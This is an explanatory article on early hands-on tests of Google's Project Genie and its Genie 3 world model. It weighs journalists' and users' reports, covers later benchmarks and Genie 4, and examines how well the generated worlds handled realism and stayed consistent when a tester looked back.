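# Early hands-on tests of Google's Project Genie: what journalists and users found

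## What is Project Genie, and what could a tester do with it in January 2026?

Project Genie is a Google web app that turns a text prompt or a picture into a world the user can walk, drive or fly around in for a short time. It opened on 29 January 2026 to adults in the United States who paid for Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive AI plan. The app runs on Genie 3, a model that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced on 5 August 2025 and at first shared only with a small group of academics and creators. The January launch let a wider public try the model for the first time. Until then, DeepMind had mostly shown it in its own recordings.

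### World models

Genie 3 is a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to a user's actions. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads Genie's development with Jack Parker-Holder, compared it with a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. A language model learns a representation of language by learning to predict the next word, while a world model learns to predict what will happen next in a scene, given what somebody in the scene is doing. In Fruchter's example, a ball on the floor should start rolling if the user bumps into it.

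Anything Genie 3 gets right about rolling balls, water or mirrors comes from its training data, not from rules written by programmers. In The Verge's *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, DeepMind product manager Diego Rivas described that data as mainly publicly available material from the web.

Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model", and calls it the first work to train one on visual data. DeepMind's series began with Genie 1 in February 2024, followed by Genie 2 in December 2024. DeepMind demonstrated both but released neither to the public, according to *World Model News* (2026), the newsletter of Starling Lab, a Stanford and University of Southern California project on data integrity. Genie 3 was DeepMind's first world model to respond to a user in real time.

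### How Genie 3 makes a world

An ordinary video game stores its level as a three-dimensional model. Each wall has a position, and a program called a game engine works out what the wall looks like from where the player is standing. If the player turns away, the wall is still in the computer's memory.

In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe a model that creates its worlds frame by frame, using the description of the world, the frames it has already made and the user's latest input. This is called autoregressive generation. The model has no game engine and does not store objects such as walls. When the user presses the key for "forward", the model predicts what a camera would show after moving forward a little, and the app displays that picture. The model then uses the new picture, along with the earlier ones and the next key press, to predict the next frame. At 24 frames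 a second, it has about 42 milliseconds for each frame.

So the user explores a video that responds to the keyboard. Whitwam (2026), in *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds from a photo*, also notes that these are not technically 3D worlds, even though they feel like them. Starling Lab adds that Genie 3 generates an area only when the user turns to look at it.

Other techniques for building explorable scenes, such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, use an explicit 3D representation, so the scene's geometry stays fixed. In Genie 3, a building looks the same on a second visit only if the model can recreate it from earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this visual memory extends back about one minute. They also explain that this task is harder than generating a whole video at once because each frame feeds into the ones after it, so small errors accumulate. In their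 view, the benefit of this approach is that it produces worlds that are "far more dynamic and rich" than the 3D methods allow.

### One session, from prompt to video

A session began with two text boxes, one for the environment and one for the character. The character could be nearly anything, since it was mainly there to give the user something to steer. Google Labs, the Google division that hosts the app, offers sample prompts. One describes a photorealistic alpine meadow with a log cabin and three snowy peaks, and a shiba inu with "highly responsive controls". Another puts a vintage roadster on an alien landscape with "reactive dust physics". A game developer would program the controls and the dust, but a Project Genie user could only request them in words and see what came out.

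In Google's *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, McHugh-Johnson (2026) recommends writing prompts as short, declarative statements. But one of Google Labs' sample prompts, about a cardboard box with legs on a workbench, runs to two dense paragraphs and includes a head-butt for shoving objects, although the app had no separate key for it.

Users could also start from their own picture. McHugh-Johnson advises choosing one with the character in the centre and enough background to define the environment.

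The app turned these inputs into a world sketch, a still preview image of the explorable world. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image-generation model, made the sketch, and the user could ask it for changes before Genie 3 generated the world. TechCrunch reporter Rebecca Bellan found that the edits mostly worked, though she got purple hair after asking for green (*I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*, Bellan, 2026). The use of two models matters for interpreting the early tests, because a wrong hair colour in the sketch is a fault in the image model, and Genie 3 then starts from the faulty picture.

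At this stage, the user also chose between a first-person view, through the character's eyes, and a third-person view, with the character visible. The world started after a few seconds.

The W, A, S and D keys moved the character, the space bar made it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turned the camera. Harper notes in *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here* that these were the only controls in every world. A character with wings used the same keys as one with wheels. A bar at the top of the screen showed how much of the one-minute session remained.

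When the time ran out, the user could download a video of the trip, write a new prompt or go back in. Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, the app's help page, says that "revisiting" a world regenerates it from the same prompts and can give different results. This is because Genie 3 stores no map of the world, so the downloaded video is the only lasting record of what the user saw.

Users could take a world from the app's gallery, or press a button for a random one, and "remix" it by building on its prompt. Google had made some of the gallery's worlds partly as tests. Google Labs invites users to try out Genie's memory in one where a blue orb leaves a trail of paint across a blank white space. Another tests memory with footprints in the snow on a mountain path.

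### The limits, and the reason for the 60 seconds

Each world lasted 60 seconds and ran at about 720p and 24 frames a second. The frame rate may often have been lower, since Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, which still described Genie 3 in March 2026, gave a range of 20 to 24 frames a second.

To use Project Genie, a tester had to be at least 18, live in the United States and have a personal AI Ultra subscription, which cost $249.99 a month. The business version of the plan did not include access. Everyone else could view Google's demonstrations but could not make a world. Making worlds did not use AI credits, so subscribers lost only time when a prompt failed, though Google warns on its help page of queues when demand is high.

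Project Genie capped sessions at 60 seconds, although DeepMind had announced in August 2025 that Genie 3 could support a few minutes of continuous interaction. Fruchter gave Bellan two reasons for the cap, the first of which was hardware. During a session, he said, "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours", so shorter turns let Google serve more people. Google cannot make a Genie world once and send out copies, as it can with a video, because the world depends on which keys its user presses next.

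Fruchter's second reason, he said, was that testing beyond 60 seconds would add less and less because the environments respond to the user in only limited ways.

Later prices make the hardware reason easy to believe. In November 2026 Google began selling developers access to Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, at about $6.05 per minute of video, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (凤凰网, 2026). At that rate a $250 subscription would buy about 41 minutes a month. This is only a rough guide, because it is the list price of a newer model and not what a Genie 3 session cost Google in January. Google also limits paying developers to two, five or ten simultaneous sessions, depending on their tier.

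The one-minute cap is about as long as the visual memory that DeepMind claims for Genie 3. If a tester turned around in January and found that something had changed, the original detail had appeared at most a minute earlier, so by DeepMind's figure the model should still have been able to reproduce it.

### What Google left out, and what it admitted

The biggest omission was what DeepMind calls promptable world events. In the August 2025 demonstrations, a user could type an instruction while the world was running to change the weather or add an object or character. *Project Genie*, the launch announcement (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), lists these events among the Genie 3 abilities that the app did not yet include. January's testers therefore had to specify everything they wanted in the prompt and the sketch before the one-minute session began. After that, they could move, jump and look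 around, but any other change had to come from the model. The worlds also had no sound.

Rivas and colleagues named three weaknesses at launch. Worlds might not look true to life, or might stray from the prompt, the picture or real-world physics. Characters could be hard to control or slow to respond, and Google's help page lists the known faults of this kind. The third weakness was the 60-second limit. The first is so broad that it covers almost any bad result, and readers had to wait for testers outside the company to learn how often worlds went wrong and which prompts were risky.

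DeepMind had described the limits of the underlying model, Genie 3, in more detail five months earlier. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that it could not reproduce real locations with perfect geographic accuracy and that modelling interactions between several independent characters remained an open research problem. Legible text often appeared only when the user had included the words in the description. They also said that characters could directly perform only a small range of actions, which fits the short list of keys in the app.

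According to the help page, the quality of the video stream may drop when Google's servers are busy. A blurred world in an early test could therefore have been caused by the model or by heavy traffic during launch week, and testers had no simple way to tell which.

### Later versions

Google's help page still listed the 60-second cap in October 2026. 凤凰网 reports that Google raised the limit for a single Genie 3 session to three minutes in November, when it brought Genie 4 into the app. That fits Fruchter's account of the cap as a way to share out hardware, although Google upgraded other parts of Genie 3 at the same time.

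Genie 4 also generates sound and accepts typed changes while a world is running, neither of which Project Genie could do in January. It uses the same basic method, working frame by frame without building lasting 3D objects, and its output for developers is still 720p at 24 frames a second.

The main changes after the launch came in this order:

- 19 May 2026: Google added worlds that start from Street View images of places in the United States. It also began opening the app to subscribers worldwide on the $200 AI Ultra plan, as Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026), in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*, announced.
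- 27 October 2026: DeepMind presented Genie 4 in a post by Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*. Only trusted testers could use it at first. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, though Google concedes that longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies.
- 18 November 2026: Genie 4 reached AI Ultra subscribers in Project Genie, according to Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*. Subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list.
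- 19 November 2026: Developers gained access to the model through Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), the company's service for building its models into other software.

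## Who had actually used it, and how far can their reports be trusted?

Much of the launch coverage of Project Genie came from writers who had not used it, or who did not say whether they had. The Verge, TechCrunch and Starling Lab's newsletter ran their own tests, and some users posted about worlds they had made. Other outlets mostly repeated The Verge's findings or described clips that Google and users had put online. None of these early testers worked through a fixed set of prompts or counted failures. Academic researchers did so later, in benchmarks published between May and October 2026.

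### First-hand tests

Jay Peters, a senior reporter at The Verge who covers technology and gaming, published his test on launch day, 29 January. Google gave him access before it opened the app to subscribers, as Kotaku also notes. He tried two worlds that Google had designed, the one with the paint-trailing orb and one with a backyard racetrack. Then he wrote prompts for imitations of three Nintendo games: Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild. The app blocked his attempt to create a world based on Kingdom Hearts. He told readers that Google probably had other uses in mind.

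A reporter who relies on a company for early access has some reason to be kind to it, and Peters also interviewed two members of the Genie team, Rivas and Fruchter. The access and interviews do not seem to have softened his verdict. In The Verge, he called the result "much worse than an actual handcrafted video game". In a later newsletter column, *AI can't make good video game worlds yet* (Peters, 2026), he described Project Genie as "an underwhelming glimpse into what may come". The column should not count as a second, independent test because it is by the same tester.

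Peters complained of input lag, the delay between pressing a key and seeing the result, but acknowledged that the Wi-Fi in his office is generally poor. The lag persisted when he moved closer to the router, so weak Wi-Fi was probably not the whole cause. However, he could not separate the model's own delay from delays elsewhere on the internet or on Google's servers.

Rebecca Bellan's article for TechCrunch also draws on her own sessions and an interview with Fruchter. Her worlds included the marshmallow castle that gave the article its title. She has no obvious stake in the outcome. Her test is especially useful because she reported on the world sketches as well as the worlds, which helps show which of the two models made a given mistake.

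Starling Lab published its test on 2 February, four days after the launch, when anyone with the right US subscription could use Project Genie. Its writer gave the app a single 1930s Dorothea Lange photograph of migrant workers and walked around in the scene it generated. The scene began to degrade after about 30 seconds.

Starling Lab has a stake because it works on ways to authenticate media, including a "nutrition label" for synthetic images and video, and a very convincing fake supports the case for that work. The lab wrote that a casual viewer could easily mistake the scene for a real place, but this is the writer's guess, and the newsletter does not report showing the scene to anyone. Its account of the decay after 30 seconds is easier to trust because it weakens the lab's own warning.

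### Individual users

Google gave several users access before the public had it. The better-known people who posted about using it include Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about new AI tools, and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games. Epic makes Unreal Engine, one of the main programs for building conventional video games, so Sweeney has a commercial interest in how well a model can work without a game engine.

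Justine Moore works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. In August 2025 she co-hosted a podcast interview with two of the developers, Parker-Holder and Fruchter. The introduction to *Google DeepMind Lead Researchers on Genie 3 & the Future of World-Building* (Midha, Mascorro and colleagues, 2025) called the model's memory "such a breakthrough". Moore came to the app as an enthusiast, though none of this makes her clips misleading.

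Some commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, also described their own sessions. Many people there write under user names, so readers often cannot check who they work for.

Social media posts provide very little evidence. TechSpot reproduced one from launch day whose author was delighted with a "video game of Main Street USA" that had taken five seconds to make. The post does not include the prompt or say how many worlds the author had made before choosing that one. People tend to share clips that surprised them because the world was unusually good or went wrong in a funny way, so ordinary, slightly disappointing sessions are less likely to appear.

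### Sidhu's session with the developers

New Atlas' *Google AI lets you explore any virtual world you can dream up* is enthusiastic about the app, but its writer says he had not tried it. He was in India, where it was not yet available. To see it in use, he relied on Bilawal Sidhu, a YouTuber who had interviewed Parker-Holder and Rivas and gone through live examples.

Sidhu's session is unusual first-hand evidence because the app's developers took part. They know better than anyone which prompts tend to work, so a good world in that session is a poor guide to what a new subscriber would get. The bugs are more informative, because New Atlas reports that they appeared from time to time even with the developers there.

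The same article shows the risk of judging from promotional material. It praises a clip from Google's launch video of a ball that leaves a trail of paint. Peters steered what appears to be the same ball and found that the paint was sometimes missing when he returned to a place he had already painted.

### Coverage that borrowed its results

Three of the articles that a reader was most likely to come across took their test results from Peters:

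- Whitwam, writing for Ars Technica, explained the app from Google's announcement. For what happened when somebody tried to copy Nintendo games, Whitwam cited The Verge.
- PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* judged from short clips that Genie 3 kept its worlds continuous and apparently handled physics reliably. It then cited The Verge for a demo that had failed to stay continuous.
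- Kotaku based its account of the Nintendo imitations on Peters's article and videos.

Peters's finding also changed in Kotaku's retelling. Kotaku described "playable" knock-offs with a "usable paraglider", whereas Peters had written that input lag made his worlds "basically unplayable". Both descriptions have some basis, since the character did respond to the keys, but a reader of Kotaku alone would expect a much better experience than Peters had.

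TechSpot also cited The Verge, along with users' posts, and Video Games Chronicle's *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* pointed to examples that users had posted. A reader of all these articles might think that half a dozen outlets had independently reached similar conclusions, but one reporter did most of the testing behind them.

It is unclear whether Harper used Genie for his HotHardware article, so it is best read as an opinion on what others had shown. He calls the results "eye-opening" and suggests that Genie may be the most impressive world model yet, but never says that he generated a world. In one of his examples, Link, the hero of the Zelda games, opens a paraglider without the player pressing a button for it. Peters reported the same thing. Harper also writes that users can alter a world with additional prompts, but in January they could do this only before the world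 started or by remixing it.

### What a handful of sessions can establish

A single clear sighting is enough to prove that a fault can happen. When Peters watched part of a racetrack turn into grass, he showed that Genie 3 can replace one surface with another during a one-minute session.

Peters's report is weak evidence of how often this happens. He described five worlds that ran, and in three of them something appeared, vanished or changed for no reason (the paint, the track and, in the Zelda imitation, a brief second Link). Even if he had picked the five at random from everything users make, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%. He did not pick them at random, and journalists naturally tend to write about sessions in which something notable happened.

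Not seeing a fault is also weak evidence that it is rare. If a fault affected 26% of worlds, a user who explored ten would have about a 5% chance of never seeing it (0.74^10). So ten worlds without the fault can rule out one that affects a third of all worlds, but not one that affects a fifth.

Peters suspected that the paraglider opened because the model had learned from the many online videos of people playing Breath of the Wild. If he is right, famous games may be unusually easy for Genie 3, and a test made up largely of Nintendo imitations could also overstate some of its abilities.

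Testers could not really repeat each other's tests either, because the same prompt can produce a different world each time and Google was changing the app during the testing. Shortly before Peters published, the app stopped accepting his Super Mario 64 prompts.

The early reports are most convincing where independent testers had similar problems in different worlds. Peters lost part of a cartoonish racetrack, and Starling Lab watched textures soften in a realistic scene made from an old photograph. Despite their different inputs and interests, both saw a world deteriorate in under a minute. This is good evidence of a general weakness, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

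### Later evaluations that counted

At least three research teams have since tested Genie 3 more systematically. Their papers all came out before Genie 4 reached the app, so their results, like the early testers' reports, may not hold for the newer model.

*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) compared 20 models, including Genie 3, on the same 158 navigation tasks. Each task began with a picture and a series of movements such as "forward" or "turn left". The researchers estimated the camera's path from the finished video and compared it with the path the commands should have produced. Genie 3 scored 73.3 out of 100, fifth among the six models that took keyboard-style commands. It ranked second in that group for consistency and first for physics.

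Most of these scores are averages on a scale, which don't show how often a world failed. The exception is a figure that no early tester could have produced. A program checked for sudden cuts, where the video jumps to a different shot, and found them in about 6% of Genie 3's videos.

Ying and colleagues work at Fudan University and at Meituan, a Chinese technology company whose LongCat-Video model is among the 20. To check their automatic scores, they had 400 people compare videos without knowing which model had made each one. The human and automatic rankings agreed closely, although each check covered only four to six models.

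*WorldRoamBench* (June 2026) is a benchmark for how stable a world stays over a long session. It also gives every model the same movement commands, translated into whatever form the model accepts. It treats Genie 3 as a black box, examining its output without access to the model itself.

In October, *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took the closest look at the app. The researchers built nine scenes in Unity, a widely used game engine, and carried out matching movements in Unity and in each world model they tested. They generally ran each Project Genie test five times to see how much the results varied.

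In one scene, a rolling ball should hit an object, topple it and set off a cascade. Project Genie completed this sequence in 3 of 15 runs. An automatic judge scored the runs, and it makes some mistakes, since it passed only 13 of 15 runs from Unity. With 15 runs, the 95% range for Project Genie's success rate is wide, from about 4% to 48%. The ball struck in three different ways, with five runs each, and all three successes came from one of them.

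Anecdotes can mislead because the quality of the controls varied between scenes. Hu and colleagues measured whether things moved in the commanded direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a negative number means movement roughly the wrong way. Project Genie scored 0.98 and 0.99 in two scenes and −0.33 in a third, which also involved rolling a ball. A tester who tried only one of these scenes could have concluded that the controls were excellent, or that they did not work.

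Several *WMEval* authors work for Unity, which sells the kind of software that world models might one day replace. PC Gamer reported that Unity's share price dipped in the week Project Genie launched. The benchmark also treats Unity's simulation as the correct answer, so a world model loses marks for any difference from it, including differences a viewer might find natural. This matters most for the liquid-in-a-bottle test, because *WMEval* describes its reference there as stylized and not a general simulation of fluids. It matters much less for the toppling test, since Unity's involvement does not change whether the objects fell over.

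## Which kinds of worlds came out well, and which badly?

In the early tests, Project Genie did better with cartoons and fantasy than with realistic scenes. Bellan got excellent worlds from prompts for watercolour, anime or classic cartoon styles. Photorealistic and cinematic prompts tended to fail, often producing something that looked like a video game instead of real people in a real setting.

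Starling Lab seems to contradict her. Its writer walked around a world made from an old photograph and found it realistic enough to be "uncomfortable".

### The marshmallow castle

Bellan based her first world on a childhood fantasy. She asked for a marshmallow castle in the clouds, with a chocolate sauce river and candy trees, in the style of claymation (films animated with clay models). The castle had puffy spires and turrets in white and pastel colours, and she liked it so much that she called the demo "deeply impressive" despite finding faults elsewhere.

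A claymation castle is probably an easy subject because the style hides mistakes. Clay models have simple shapes and move a little stiffly, so a lumpy turret or an awkward walk looks deliberate, whereas it would look like an error in a photorealistic world. Viewers also have no real marshmallow castle to compare it with. Bellan asked for a chocolate river and later describes a chocolate moat, but she doesn't count this as a fault.

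Low standards can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who watches anime would notice a poor imitation of it, and Bellan thought the app did well in several styles. Cartoons and animation are also plentiful online, so Genie 3 was probably trained on many examples of each style.

Worlds that looked good could still work poorly. In Peters's test, part of a cartoonish racetrack turned to grass, and his Nintendo look-alikes were recognizable but hard to play.

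### The office and the stuffed toy

Bellan also made worlds from her own photographs and found the results mixed. She uploaded a picture of her office and asked for an exact match. The world had some of the same furnishings, including a wooden desk, plants and a grey couch, but they were arranged differently. She thought it looked "sterile, digital, not lifelike".

The first of these two separate faults is that the world did not match the place. One photograph can't show a whole room, so the app had to make up whatever was behind the camera. That doesn't explain why it moved the furniture, because the photograph with the grey couch in it presumably also showed where the couch stood.

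The second fault is that the room did not look real at all, which even somebody who had never been there might have noticed.

It was a fair test of what Google had advertised. In their launch announcement, Rivas and colleagues said that Genie 3's consistency made it possible to simulate "any real-world scenario", and gave exploring locations and historical settings as examples. They also warned that worlds might not look completely true to life.

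Another photograph, of Bellan's desk with a stuffed toy, worked better. Project Genie animated the toy and let her move it around the space, and other objects occasionally reacted as it went past.

The toy gave the app an obvious character to animate, which fits Google's later advice on choosing pictures. Bellan was also judging this world differently. She wanted the office to be an exact copy, but she had no real example of a stuffed toy walking across a desk to compare this world with.

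### Inside a Dorothea Lange photograph

Starling Lab's photograph of migrant workers dates from the Dust Bowl, the years of drought and dust storms on the American plains in the 1930s. Within seconds, the newsletter's writer was walking around in a Project Genie world based on it, with a shack ahead. When the writer turned around, there was a landscape that wasn't in the photograph, and its dusty period detail matched the rest.

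For about 30 seconds the lighting stayed consistent, the buildings were plausible and the space made sense. Then the textures began to soften and the shapes became less distinct.

In this test, one realistic world held up for only about half of the 60 seconds available. That is still long enough to raise Starling Lab's main worry, that people could mistake such scenes for real footage. A user could download the video, cut off the second half and post the rest. According to the newsletter, nothing in the picture marks where the photograph ends and the invented scenery begins, and the file carries no metadata to identify it as synthetic.

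### Why did the office fail when the 1930s scene worked?

The two testers may have seen similar quality and judged it differently. Neither tried the other's photograph, so this is an interpretation, but there are several reasons to think their results conflict less than they seem to.

Bellan could check the world against her memory of her office, while Starling Lab's writer knew the photograph but couldn't check the land around it. If Genie 3 put a shack where there had really been a field, the writer would never find out. The writer comes close to making this point in the newsletter, since they could tell the real parts from the invented ones only by knowing the original picture.

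This explains why Bellan noticed the wrong layout, but not why her office looked sterile. The difference in subject probably matters more there. A modern office has clean surfaces and straight edges, so a slightly simplified version looks like computer graphics. Dust and weathered wood are irregular, so small errors are harder to spot. Lange's photographs from this period are also black and white, and viewers expect less fine detail from an old picture.

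People may also be part of the explanation. Bellan complained that cinematic worlds did not look like real people in a real setting. Starling Lab praised the lighting, architecture and period detail, but said nothing about how people looked or moved, even though the photograph was of migrant workers. Most viewers quickly notice an odd face or walk, so a scene of mainly land and buildings is an easier test.

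Genie 3 may also have had more source material for the Dust Bowl than for Bellan's office. Photographs of the Dust Bowl, many by Lange, are famous and widely reproduced, while almost everything specific to the office had to come from one picture.

One person could distinguish between some of these explanations by making worlds from both photographs and showing the first 30 seconds of each to people who knew neither place. If the viewers found the office convincing, Bellan's verdict probably came mainly from her familiarity with it. If they also found it sterile, the problem was in the world itself.

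### Otters and a blizzard

The users who posted their own worlds mostly chose subjects that suited the app. Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor, made worlds with otters. Few viewers know exactly how an otter should move, so they are less likely to notice mistakes in its movement than in a person's. Justine Moore of a16z also posted her own scenes. Both sets of clips help show what the app could do when it worked well.

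Chandler Kilpatrick tried a more realistic subject in *Google Just Unveiled AI-Generated Worlds* (2026), written for Learn Prompting, a website that teaches people to use AI tools. Kilpatrick made a world where the user flies around Chicago during a blizzard, and was enthusiastic about the app but warned that its worlds "aren't always 'realistic'".

Chicago is a real place, so a resident could check the result as Bellan checked her office. Kilpatrick doesn't say whether the streets and towers matched the real ones. A blizzard would make mismatches harder to see, because heavy snow hides distant buildings.

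Kilpatrick says the 60-second limit exists mainly because quality falls, but names no source. Fruchter gave Bellan other reasons for the limit, but if other realistic worlds softened as quickly as Starling Lab's did, longer sessions would have made the app look worse.

### Sweeney's two old games

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, asked for worlds based on two games from the early 1990s. Jill of the Jungle, in which the heroine runs and jumps through a jungle seen from the side, came out reasonably well. ZZT turned into something like *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film set in a dark, neon-lit Los Angeles. The original ZZT is a flat game seen from above, and its walls, creatures and hero are all text characters.

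Sweeney programmed both games himself, so he knew exactly what the result should look like, as Bellan did with her office.

Peters's Nintendo imitations fit the idea that Project Genie handles famous subjects well and obscure ones badly. Sweeney's results fit it less neatly, since both of his games are obscure compared with Zelda and one of them still worked.

The names may explain the difference. A system that does not recognize Jill of the Jungle can still get a woman and a jungle from the title, and those alone make a fair likeness of the game. The title ZZT gives no such description, so if the system did not recognize it, it had to invent a setting, and a futuristic city is a common one in games and films.

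ZZT is also a difficult subject even for a system trained on it, because there is no agreed way a flat screen of text characters should look to someone walking around inside it. Genie 3 was also known to have trouble producing legible text.

Sweeney's two requests can't show which explanation is right. A useful follow-up test would describe ZZT without naming it, as a dark maze with coloured letters and symbols for walls and monsters. If that worked, the name was the problem, and users with obscure subjects could describe what they wanted to see instead.

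### Faults in the preview image

Some of these failures may have come from the separate image model that made the world sketch, rather than from Genie 3. The sketch could already have contained the wrong style, the misplaced couch or the neon city. But Starling Lab's textures softened during the session, so the softening must have come from Genie 3 or the video stream.

Testers could often correct such faults before entering a world. Kilpatrick changed the weather in one sketch several times before starting the world. Bellan's edits also mostly worked, with exceptions such as the purple hair.

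Bellan doesn't say whether her office furniture had already changed position in the sketch, or whether the sketches for her cinematic worlds already looked like games. Her results show that Project Genie as a whole was weak at realism, but not which of its models was responsible. Saving each sketch to compare with the first frame of its world would have shown which one was.

With the preview, a subscriber could also spot a lifeless room or the wrong city and fix it or give up before waiting for a world. The preview could not show problems that developed later, such as the decay in the Dust Bowl scene.

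### What Google advised

In Google's March 2026 prompting guide, McHugh-Johnson presents photorealism as one choice alongside cartoons and video games, without saying that one might work better than another. The guide recommends including details such as whether a forest is lush or wintry, whether a city is busy or empty, what the weather is like, and which buildings or objects are there. It also suggests asking Gemini, Google's chatbot, to help rewrite a prompt.

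The examples in the guide are more cautious than its advice. The characters it suggests are a tiny blue giraffe, a giant pixelated doll and a goldfish, none of them human, and one of its settings is a moon made of cheese. The examples may only be meant to make the guide fun, but anyone who copied them would avoid the realistic people that Bellan found so disappointing.

On its help page, Google recommends making a real-world scene "more game-like" if the user can't control the character. Google doesn't say whether this makes the picture look better, so the advice isn't an admission that realistic worlds looked poor.

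The advice still suggests that realistic scenes caused more than one kind of problem. This may be because many game videos show a camera following one character that responds to a player, while ordinary footage of streets and offices rarely does. If Genie 3 learned its controls partly from game videos, scenes that resemble games would be easier to steer. Such training could also explain why Bellan's cinematic worlds drifted towards looking like a game. Google has not confirmed either explanation.

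The remedy didn't suit users who wanted realism, because someone trying to walk through a copy of their own office could get better control only by making it look less like their office.

### Does Genie 4 look more realistic?

Genie 4 probably produces more realistic worlds than Genie 3, but the evidence so far comes mainly from Google's own demonstrations. Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's launch report, which describes Genie 4 as "far more photorealistic" than Genie 3, with better physics and more human-like characters. These improvements address Bellan's complaints. Fruchter had told her in January that the team hoped to make the worlds more realistic.

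The launch report is not a test like Bellan's, in which a reporter chose the prompts and described the failures. The footage that Google released also has visible faults. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected several that viewers had spotted. In one clip, a motorcyclist in Hong Kong starts without a helmet, as Google's prompt specified, but later has one, an error that could occur even if each frame looked real.

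Google also says it shortened the demonstration sequences, as Popular AI points out. With the Lange photograph, the first half-minute looked good and the trouble came afterwards, so a short clip from Genie 3 could have looked convincing too.

In May, Google had added Street View worlds, which are based on real places. In the announcement, Rivas and colleagues also said that Genie was helping Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, to simulate "hyper-realistic" roads. That suggests the technology can produce realistic scenes for a specialized purpose, though "hyper-realistic" is Google's description and simulating a subscriber's office is a different task. In the app, users choose both a Street View location and a style, so the result need not be a faithful copy of the place.

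Subscribers can now use Genie 4. Bellan's office would be a good first test of it, because she could check whether the couch was in the right place and whether the room still looked sterile.

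## Did a world stay the same when the tester looked back?

In launch week, Bellan and Peters reached different conclusions about consistency, meaning whether a place or object is the same when the user looks back at it. Bellan turned back to places she had already seen and mostly found them unchanged. Peters found missing paint and a road that had become grass, and he stopped trusting his worlds.

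### Missing paint, a lost road and a second Link

Peters's clearest test took place in "Rollerball", a snowy world where a rolling ball leaves a trail of paint. Google suggests this world for trying out Genie's memory. Peters wrote in The Verge that during his minute there, paint was sometimes missing from places where he had already rolled, and the ball occasionally stopped laying down paint.

The second fault makes the first harder to interpret. A bare patch could mean that Genie 3 had lost a streak it once showed, or that the ball had crossed that spot without painting it. Peters blamed the memory, and he probably saw most of the trail as he made it, since he was steering the ball. The video that users can download after a session would show whether the paint was ever there.

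In "Backyard Racetrack", another world that Google had designed, part of the track turned into grass near the end of the session. Peters doesn't say whether he had already driven over that stretch, so the model may have failed either to reproduce a place it had already shown or to continue the road into a new area.

The third change was a second Link that briefly appeared in Peters's imitation of Breath of the Wild. He mentions this only in passing. The changes to the paint and grass bothered him more, and made him feel that he couldn't trust the worlds "to stay consistent from moment to moment".

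### Bellan's second mug

DeepMind's researchers had said that Genie 3 could remember what it had generated, so Bellan went back to parts of her worlds to see whether they had stayed the same. They mostly had. She says the memory failed only once, in a world where a cat explored a desk. When she turned back to the right side of the desk, a second mug had appeared.

The extra mug and the extra Link are similar mistakes because each is a copy of something already in the scene. Either can look normal in a single frame. A desk could easily have two mugs on it, so a viewer has to compare the frame with earlier ones to see that anything is wrong.

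Bellan may have missed other changes. People are poor at spotting small differences in a cluttered scene after looking away, so a pen that had moved a few centimetres would be easy to overlook. A missing streak of paint is easier to notice on Rollerball's white ground.

### Why did they reach different verdicts?

One interpretation is that Bellan and Peters checked different kinds of things. Bellan looked for objects the model had placed in the world, such as the items on a desk, while Peters looked for marks his own actions had left, which are probably harder to preserve.

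Genie 3 uses both its earlier frames and the description of the world. If the description mentions a desk, the model can draw a reasonable desk even when it makes poor use of the earlier frames. But no description could include the route Peters would steer the ball along, so the paint trail appeared only in the frames made after he started rolling. If the model makes poor use of those frames, it can draw bare snow, which is still a plausible picture of a snowy field.

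The racetrack counts against this explanation, because the road was part of Google's design and some of it vanished anyway. So does a DeepMind example video in which a character paints a wall, turns around and looks back to find the paint in the same place, as the German technology site heise describes in *Genie 3*. Peters's article on the August 2025 announcement, *Google's new AI model creates video game worlds in real time*, had also reported Google's claim that paint on a wall or writing on a chalkboard would stay in place for about a minute.

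So Genie 3 could keep a user's marks at least some of the time, although Google chose which recording to publish. Paint on a wall may also be easier to preserve than a long trail across open snow, because the model can use the wall to place the paint, while one stretch of snow looks much like another.

Chance could also explain the disagreement. Neither tester said how many times they looked back. If each looked back five times and Genie 3 had a 20% chance of getting something wrong each time, there would be about a 39% chance that one tester saw at least two failures while the other saw one or none. The tester who saw more failures would probably describe the world as unreliable, while the other would probably describe a good memory with an occasional lapse.

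A fairer comparison would put objects and marks in the same world. A tester could roll a trail of paint past a mug, turn away for ten seconds and look back, then repeat this in 20 or 30 sessions. If the mug was still there much more often than the paint, the difference between objects and marks would be real.

### How can a model without a map remember a place?

Genie 3 keeps a place stable by referring to frames it has already made. Bellan's desk is a convenient example:

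1. The user looks at a desk with a mug on its right side. The frames that show the mug become part of the history that the model can use.
2. The user turns left, and the mug slides off the right edge of the picture. The earlier frames still show it.
3. The user turns right again. A new strip of picture comes into view, and the model has to fill it. From the key presses and the earlier frames, it can predict that this strip should show the end of the desk, with the mug where it was before.
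4. If the model makes poor use of the earlier frames, it fills the strip with something that merely suits a desk. That could be a bare surface or a second mug.

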